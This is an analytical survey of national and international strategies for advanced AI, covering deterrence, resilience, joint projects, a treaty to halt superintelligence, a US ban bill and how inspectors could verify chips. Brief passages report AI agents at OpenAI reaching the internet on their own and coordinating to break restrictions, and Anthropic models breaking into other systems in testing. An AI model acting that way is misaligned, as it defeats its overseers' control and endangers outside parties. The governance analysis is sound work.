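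He calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also use new AI capabilities sparingly, so that it didn't seem to want to subjugate anyone. It would build up its intelligence on foreign AI, loss of control and misuse, and keep investing in AI so that it didn't fall decisively behind.

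The strategy centres on resilience. The government would hide, disperse and defend parts of the country's AI infrastructure and build spare capacity. It would also protect power and water supplies, greatly improve cybersecurity, train the public for emergencies and prepare essential services to run with damaged systems. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace came from each side's ability to retaliate after any first strike, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making first strikes routine.

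Hendrycks and Khoja would find parts of this alarming, because they predict that an opaque and heavily fortified race would cause panic. Mazarr wants fortification so that nobody is tempted to strike. Both sides can cite the Cold War. The superpowers protected their missile submarines so that they could always retaliate, but in 1972 they also agreed to limit missile defences, which left their populations exposed. These policies were compatible because submarines could retaliate without protecting cities. Data centres are harder to separate by purpose, because the same chips could run a country's defences or train the system its rival fears.

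Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest (2026) object in *Demonstrating Restraint* that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust, though they don't claim this would be easy. They ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not threaten the rival's survival even if it became able to.

A state can't prove it is peaceful just by making a large sacrifice. A peaceful state would give up as much as it would lose in a war in order to avoid one, but an aggressive state would give up even more, because it would also gain from later dominating its rival. A public promise with a penalty for breaking it works better in theory, but the penalty would have to exceed the gains from domination. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if they benefited from the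 breach.

Intentions can change too. A future president might not feel bound by an earlier one's promise, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after three years. Patell and Guest show how much this matters with a simple condition. If *p* is the chance that a currently peaceful United States will turn aggressive, China should refrain from a preventive war only when

*p* ≤ cost of the war / cost of being subjugated

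If being subjugated would be ten times as bad as the war, China can tolerate a risk of subjugation of up to 10 per cent. This limit may be less demanding than it seems, because Chinese leaders would also be unsure whether AI can give anyone such power and whether the United States would be the one to get it. If they put the chance of each at 50 per cent, and the chance that Washington would then abuse its power at 30 per cent, the combined risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 7.5 per cent, and they should hold back. Reassurance may only have to reduce their fear of an outcome they already consider uncertain.

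The same condition suggests that restraint would prevent open war more easily than covert sabotage. A war between nuclear powers could be almost as bad as subjugation, so China would accept a high risk of subjugation before starting one. A cyberattack that seemed unlikely to lead to war would be much less dangerous, so even a small risk of subjugation could justify it.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could support its promises with stronger limits on the president's war powers, internal rules on how officials use powerful AI, and instructions that make models respect other countries' sovereignty. They also explore technical ways to make domination difficult or impossible, but consider some very speculative. Any arrangement would have to cover private companies in some way. Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind,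 as evidence of American state power, so a promise that bound only the government might not reassure them much.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, place less weight on what a rival believes. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options as possible afterwards, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The US government would make the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient, and develop ways to counter military uses of AI that could encourage an adversary to attack.

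An anonymous blog's *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026) describes the proposed institutions. A Strategic AI Response Agency would develop countermeasures quickly, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad. Both would work with the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office. Companies and the government would harden and disperse infrastructure, add backup capacity and protect key staff. The plan doesn't require a treaty or attacks on laboratories.

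A government that races to build AGI assumes that it will get there first, that the benefits will come quickly and last, that rivals won't attack in the meantime, and that its own society will cope with the disruption. Even if five such assumptions each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, all five would hold only about a third of the time. Rideout is designed for the other cases, where at least one fails. A July 2026 paper from RAND likewise argues that as AI incidents grow more common, resilience could give countries a strategic advantage, including countries that don't win the race to advanced AI.

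The blog's main criticism is that resilience might only postpone defeat if one country's AI improves itself so fast that nobody else can catch up. Hardened data centres would survive, but the weapons and cyber defences around them could be obsolete within months. Mazarr's strategy has the same weakness, though his insistence on keeping up in AI offers some protection. Supporters of MAIM would intervene before any country got that far ahead, which is the clearest advantage of their approach if such a leap is possible and they can see it coming.

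*Analytical Evaluation Report* also finds it inconsistent to doubt that spies could spot the arrival of AGI while trusting a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous applications. But the two tasks differ, because a new weapon usually requires testing, production and training for soldiers, which leave traces that a better algorithm does not. The distinction is much weaker for cyber weapons, which may leave no trace until someone uses them.

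Beijing might interpret American hardening as preparation for war or for a sudden bid for dominance, much as Hendrycks and Khoja fear. Hardening could also cost more than Frelinger and Mueller suggest when they call it relatively cheap. Spreading chips across many protected sites is less efficient than putting them in a few large ones, and the companies that own most of the data centres would have little reason to pay for protection against a foreign attack. A government that wanted this protection would have to pay for it or require it by law.

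## International projects, inspection and prohibition

An international agreement could let a government check what its rivals are building, whereas sabotage, restraint and hardening all leave it guessing. Some proposals would have states build AGI together, or separately under shared rules. Others would ban building superintelligence, either permanently or until somebody can show that it's safe.

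### Four institutions that depend on chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases a system of international control on the scarcity of AI chips. Many steps in making the best chips depend on between one and three companies, in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A handful of governments could therefore decide who gets the chips, and Belfield would make access to them the reward for accepting oversight. He describes four institutions:

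1. Domestic regulation: companies notify their government before a large training run. Later they also submit a risk assessment, and eventually they may need approval. Data centres report how their chips are used, and independent testers examine models before release.
2. An International AI Agency: this would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would set common standards, check that members follow them and share the benefits of AI.
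3. A Secure Chips Agreement: this would be modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any state that didn't meet the agency's standards.
4. An allied public-private partnership: the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out the largest training runs together.

The export ban would give the agency its power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already works this way, by restricting nuclear exporters from supplying states that don't accept IAEA safeguards. Chips suit this method better than uranium in one respect, because they go out of date within a few years and a state can't rely on a stockpile for long. The ban would also leave most of the electronics trade alone. Belfield and his colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are advanced enough to matter.

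Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China, because the United States and its allies fear Chinese espionage and China objects to the existing export controls. Inspectors would then mostly visit the countries that the United States is least worried about. The agency could still stop companies from moving to a friendly country with lax rules. It could also offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the export controls didn't do when Belfield wrote.

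Time is another difficulty. The IAEA opened in 1957, and its members took thirteen years to agree on a model for inspections. Belfield accepts that his institutions might take years or decades to build, so they wouldn't be ready if AGI arrived within five years.

### How a joint project compares with the alternatives

Belfield ranks three kinds of Western project on seven tests, where 1 is the best rank and 3 the worst.

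| Test | What it asks | Corporate | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | Would people accept it as fair, with benefits widely shared? | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Secure** | Can it stop thieves from taking the model? | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Safe** | Would it deploy AI only after rigorous testing? | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Non-adversarial** | Does it avoid provoking a race? | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Peaceful** | Does it avoid provoking a conflict? | 2 | 3 | 1 |
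| **Not prone to misuse** | Does it keep its owners from abusing their power? | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Feasible** | Could it really happen? | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five tests and last on feasibility. Much of the case for it is that several democratic governments would have to agree before anyone used the system. That would make it harder for one president to use it against opponents at home, and would help convince other countries that nobody would use it to dominate them. A national project would be more secure, since fewer governments would have access to its secrets.

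Adding up the ranks gives the allied project 10 and the others 16 each, but the totals mean little. Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and the tests for avoiding a race and avoiding a conflict overlap. Feasibility also differs from the other tests, because a project has to start before it can make anyone safer.

The allied project's ranking as the most peaceful option is also doubtful. Belfield hopes that pooling resources would give it a clear lead over any Chinese project. Beijing might fear a project with such a lead more than an American project working alone, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman gave about any decisive lead.

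Belfield expected high costs to push governments towards a partnership, but private companies have been willing to spend far more than he assumed. The allies have more leverage through their control of the supply chain. The best chips can't be made without machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Belfield suggests that allies excluded from an American project could use these resources for a project of their own. The European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which per year is roughly 2 per cent of what companies now invest in AI. A rival allied project would therefore struggle, but a threat to withhold chipmaking equipment would still be serious.

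### The Intelsat model

An international project would also need rules about who decides and who profits. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory, are poor guides because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, sold communications services over a global satellite network that it owned and ran. Its members' votes and financial returns depended on how much they had invested. The American member's share began at about 61 per cent and fell as other countries joined and used the network more.

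Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* applies this model to AGI. A small group of democracies would found the project and vote in proportion to their equity, of which the United States would hold 52 per cent. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, protect the model weights from spies and divide control of the weights and compute among themselves.

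With 52 per cent, the United States would win any vote that needed a simple majority. If important decisions required two thirds, it would need partners with about another 15 per cent. The project could divide profits by the same shares, as Intelsat did, so a country with 4 per cent of the equity would receive 4 per cent of the profits. The American majority is a political concession, since Washington is unlikely to join a project in which its allies could outvote it.

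Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. A monopoly would give the project the time for safety work that Aschenbrenner hoped to get from a clear lead. Votes alone would do little to prevent a dictatorship, because a president with physical control of the data centres could ignore them. Dividing control of the chips would be more useful. Belfield describes chips that start a large training run only after several parties have approved it cryptographically, which would give each partner a veto that didn't depend on American goodwill.

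The monopoly would cover only the members and any countries they could persuade or pressure. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two satellite networks could coexist without much danger, but two AGI projects might race each other. If AGI arrives too soon for governments to negotiate a new organisation, they could encourage wide foreign shareholding in the existing companies. That would share the profits, though small shareholders would have little say over how the technology was used.

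### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Joint ownership doesn't help if the owners can't control what they build. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California has argued for years that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers work out how to control it, which could take decades.

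They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be unacceptable, because governments already take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. An international agency wouldn't know how to make superintelligence safe any more than a company does. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause with China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the two countries would have to enforce it worldwide.

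The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. The draft limits compute at two levels:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model freely.

The treaty's upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to regulate a model. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a company couldn't train it again under the treaty. People could keep using existing models considered safe.

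Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Police and intelligence agencies would find the chips that already exist, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring that could do part of the inspection.

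A compute cap gets weaker as algorithms improve, so the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban would be harder to enforce than the cap, because a new training method may start as a few lines of mathematics that a researcher could work out at home. It would also restrict scientific publication, and many people who would accept limits on data centres would oppose that.

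Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, companies and investors would lose money, inspectors might leak secrets, and authoritarian governments might abuse the system. They considered the plan technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in November 2025, but warned that further progress in AI could undermine it. Since then, leading companies have used AI to automate more of their research, and the draft was meant to stop development before AI could automate that research.

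The AI Futures Project, whose earlier scenario *AI 2027* reached Vice President JD Vance, proposed a less drastic plan in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The researchers don't believe people can prevent superintelligence forever, but think the delay would give the world time to prepare.

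### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Some campaigners want national bans without waiting for a treaty. Miotti (2026) says in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and Britain would impose such a ban.

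The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It would also ban AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more would stop at once. That work could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

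The bill's definition narrowed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence. The version introduced on 23 September covers only systems that exceed human performance.

The bill's list of warning signs may matter more than its definition of superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to:

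- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors said today's models can automate research and hack computers. By that description, the bill would ban models already in use. It would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and it mentions recursive self-improvement without defining it.

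The criticism of the wording is fair. Any chatbot that can bluff in a card game has some ability to deceive humans, so the text would need to set a threshold. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let a model return to the market. But a model that writes good software can probably write software for AI research, and it's hard to see how its developer could remove one ability and keep the other.

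The sponsors have a stronger case that companies have already lost control of some systems. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident supports pausing risky work until companies can monitor that work, but it doesn't show that a permanent ban is necessary.

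Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who called for an AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023, says in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause may be needed, perhaps one lasting years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

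Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would instruct the new department to seek such an agreement with the State Department's help. An American pause might make Washington's request to China more credible, since the United States would already have done what it was asking China to do. But China would have less reason to negotiate if American companies had already stopped.

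Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although employees at several AI companies support it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican votes. The day before he first called for that ban, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A narrower bill would still have to specify how much use of AI in research is legal.

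### How inspectors would check

Inspectors could combine several kinds of evidence, and each has gaps.

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record each sale, from factory to scrapyard. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a buyer had secretly moved 1 per cent of its chips elsewhere, an audit of 300 chosen at random from the registry would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing:

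1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Chips could also help prove where they are by answering an encrypted signal. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres from the sender. A slow reply is less informative, because the network may be busy. The registry would miss chips from any factory that didn't report to it, as well as chips bought before it existed, unless governments found them.

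Inspectors inside a data centre can look for tampering and check the racks against the records. They might also send computational challenges to randomly chosen chips, which a chip busy with an undeclared training run would have difficulty completing on time. Working out what the chips are doing is harder, partly because some kinds of work look alike. Reinforcement learning, for example, can look like serving customers, because the model spends much of its training producing answers. OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents on the internet, which suggests that outsiders with less access might miss more.

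Countries may also refuse to let inspectors in. The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, so the first major arms control agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield proposes inspecting only the largest data centres, and only for tampering, which would protect secrets but reveal less.

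Electricity use is easier to monitor from a distance. A large data centre needs power lines, substations and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images, and utilities know how much electricity it uses. But inspectors can't tell from this information whether the computing is legal, and an operator can hide a small data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of power.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a project is for, which inspectors cannot learn from chips or power bills. But they may do so very late. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

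### A hidden training run

Suppose a country has signed the MIRI treaty but decides to train a model secretly with 10²⁵ operations, ten times the legal limit. It uses H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gets 40 per cent of that in practice. The run lasts 100 days. The number of chips it needs is

10²⁵ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 24 × 3,600) ≈ 2,900

With cooling and other equipment, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the whole project uses about 4 megawatts. That's roughly the average consumption of 3,400 American homes, and a medium-sized factory could use as much. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost about $90 million. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

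| Operations | H100 chips | Power | Price of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | $9 million |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | $90 million |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | $9 billion |

The country could probably hide 2,900 chips from the registry. If 1 per cent of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 broke each year, 160,000 would leave the registry for innocent reasons, 55 times as many as the project needs. Inspectors could demand to see every broken chip, but somebody would have to collect and count them. Satellite images wouldn't show anything unusual if the computers were inside an existing factory.

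The people involved might be the biggest risk to the project. If 100 people knew about it and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of telling a foreign government, the chance that at least one would tell would be about 87 per cent. In a country that chose loyal staff and threatened their families, each person's chance might be 0.1 per cent, and the chance that at least one would tell would fall to about 10 per cent. A treaty could raise these chances by offering whistleblowers money and asylum.

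A run of 10²⁷ operations would be much harder to hide, because it would need almost 2 per cent of the chips that existed worldwide at the end of 2025 and as much power as a small city. Verification is therefore most reliable against the projects that would go furthest beyond existing models, at least with known algorithms.

But the smaller run would become more dangerous over time. If better algorithms brought a threefold gain each year, as in the FRONTIER Act example, a run of 10²⁵ operations would match one of 8 × 10²⁶ today after four years. The country might also start from the weights of an existing model, which would take less compute than training a new one. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. Without restrictions on research, the legal limit would have to keep falling.

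Even the treaty's 16-chip allowance leaves a gap in monitoring. A 16-chip cluster would take nearly five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but 18 of them linked over the internet could do it in about 100 days if slow connections didn't delay the work. Each cluster would be small enough to escape routine monitoring, although the combined run would be at the treaty's upper limit.

If inspectors found a violation, the other members would have to respond. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions for states that are reluctant to join, and a government could also use the kind of sabotage MAIM threatens. Neither would be easy to use against the United States or China, which would run the executive council.

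### Diplomacy so far

Governments haven't agreed to anything close to these proposals. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the governments that the MIRI treaty would depend on, didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

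Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel can only assess evidence and has no inspectors. Guterres can't make governments negotiate, and US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports.

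Trump made that speech in the week of Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, used the visit to call for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". Senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The US and China had already reached one narrow understanding in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither side offered a way to verify compliance.

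China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more say in global AI governance. In July 2025 China published an action plan on AI governance, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. These proposals emphasise technical standards, help for poorer countries and the role of the UN, but don't include a cap on compute or inspections of data centres.

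Xi's initiative also opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold back other countries' AI. Beijing would see Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement as close to that. China would probably want relief from export controls before it let foreign inspectors into its data centres, so a bargain might allow it to buy advanced chips if it kept them under monitoring. American officials would have to decide whether these monitored imports worried them more than the chips Chinese companies make themselves, which foreign inspectors cannot count.

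## The case against treating AGI as a strategic weapon

Many of the strategies described so far borrow from the nuclear age. They include a new Manhattan Project, a form of deterrence named after mutual assured destruction, and an agency modelled on the IAEA. Critics of this approach argue that AI is too unlike a bomb, that it will change societies slowly, or that the people who call it a superweapon profit from doing so. Someone could accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

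### What the nuclear comparison gets wrong

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She examines three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project label. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch. The heads of AI companies also make momentous decisions alone, but they decide whether to release a model, and the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. AI companies also let the public use and help improve their models, which nuclear states have never done with their weapons.

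Gibbons does find the comparison with nuclear weapons useful as a warning about concentrated power. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to approve a launch. A similar rule for AI would stop a chief executive from releasing a dangerous model alone. Gibbons wants the US government to have time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme would reduce that time because it would aim to reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

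The Manhattan Project label is also misleading about ownership. The federal government owned the bomb project, although companies such as DuPont worked on it. The Genesis Mission depends on private technology companies, and according to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, it turns America from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant".

Nuclear controls work partly because the materials are hard to make and hard to hide. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) explains that large movements of reactors, fuel or centrifuges across borders are fairly easy to notice. But nobody can withdraw an AI model once its developer has released it openly, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that AI has no physical bottleneck like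 enriched uranium. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access would gain no more time than that. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to control what people may publish.

The scarce chips in Belfield's plan are a physical bottleneck mainly for training. The countries that control the chips have much less control over who runs a copy of an existing model. Nuclear-style controls could therefore delay a rival state's project without doing much to stop a terrorist who has downloaded a model.

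Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the history of encryption as a warning. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors for itself and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example shows that security controls can block a technology that makes people safer. The comparison is weaker for AI that could help someone make a pathogen, because people could use encryption to hide a plot but not to design the weapon.

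The comparison with the nuclear bomb does explain some of AI developers' behaviour. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds that the scientists who kept working on a bomb they knew could wipe out humanity had reasons similar to those AI developers give today. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that for both technologies domestic governance is the harder and more urgent task, and should come before international frameworks.

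AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the nuclear analogy mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, it has uses throughout the economy, and its effects depend heavily on how people adopt it.

### Why adoption could matter more than a breakthrough

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Each step takes time, and a better model doesn't necessarily shorten the later ones.

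Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Safety concerns also slow adoption. An AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on the doctor's diagnosis. Even where the risks are low, people may use AI only a little. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

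If this is right, a country gains less from inventing AGI first than from using AI well, and there may be no moment when anyone wins. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience by protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and requiring companies to report accidents. These defences would help whether an attack came from an AI model, a human expert or both. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to confine powerful AI to a few organisations, because a flaw in one widely used model would then expose everyone who depends on it.

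They expressly exclude military AI, so the essay doesn't address the "wonder weapons" in Mitre and Predd's list. They also acknowledged in 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. For misuse, they rely instead on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do, which may hold for only some kinds of attack. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt a sudden shift in economic power, but a much weaker one to doubt the threat from a cyberweapon that one small unit could use.

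Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, keeps the idea of national competition but divides it into five races, which he takes from his RAND colleagues:

- to develop AGI
- to adopt AI throughout the economy
- to dominate the global AI ecosystem
- to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence services
- to avoid a disaster caused by competitors cutting corners on safety

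Jackson expects AI accidents to become a regular part of life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex, tightly connected systems some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw. Jackson thinks the country that does best will be the one that benefits most from AI once the losses from accidents are subtracted.

Suppose two countries each gain $100 billion a year from advanced AI. The first starts two years earlier but loses $40 billion a year to accidents and misuse, while the second loses $10 billion. The first country's net gain is then $60 billion a year and the second's is $90 billion. Six years after the first country starts, each has gained a total of $360 billion, and from then on the second is ahead. This assumes that the first country does not use its two-year lead to hold the second back, but people who fear a decisive advantage expect it to do so.

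### How the predictions have fared

The economy has so far behaved roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In May 2026 they cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who found average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly, but revenue measures customers' spending on AI, which can rise well before their productivity does.

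Their forecasts about AI research look weaker. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) said the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This rise fits their prediction that automation would increase without a single dramatic moment, but it leaves governments little time to adapt. They don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because a better design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as slow institutions. But they have conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

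Progress has overtaken a forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor shared with their best-known opponents, the *AI 2027* researchers. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two groups published in Asterisk in November 2025, predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem about waves that dated from 1991. Mathematicians don't need laboratories or clinical trials, so the outside limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply least in mathematics. Drug development, which needs both, would be a harder test.

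The security failures of 2026 are a more serious problem for their framework. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during testing, whereas the guide states that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Those incidents also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that accidents will do most of their damage in the country with lax rules, as with nuclear power. A model that escapes onto the internet can reach a computer in another country as easily as one nearby. Jackson's expectation of frequent accidents fits these events better.

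Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect AI to forecast elections and other political events much better than trained teams of people. This matters for strategy because a government whose AI could do so would have an advantage that didn't depend on rebuilding factories.

### Who gains from the strategic framing

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, is more concerned with why the idea of AGI is so persuasive. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he uses the term "deep hype" for exaggerated promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some uncertain time. Such promises are almost impossible to disprove and can attract money for much longer than ordinary hype about a product due soon, which fades if the product disappoints.

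People disagree about what AGI is, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this vagueness helps its promoters, because investors and officials can each imagine the version that interests them. Investors then fear missing out and officials fear falling behind. He thinks this favours people who want private companies to direct the technology with little democratic control.

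He draws on statements and documents from leading figures in AGI development. He also notes that OpenAI raised the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up while experts still disputed whether AGI was feasible. Grand promises and large investments therefore occurred together, but this doesn't show how much of the money came because of the promises, since investors may also have liked OpenAI's existing products. He calls his paper theoretical, and the paper doesn't compare companies that talk about AGI with similar ones that don't.

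Some of the industry's promises have been specific enough to check. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three forecasts for 2025 that failed. Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Altman expected fully autonomous AI to enter the workforce, and Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of all code by the end of the year. Amodei's company, Anthropic, later reported that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's own code in September 2026, nine months after his deadline. His forecast therefore looks more overconfident about timing than baseless.

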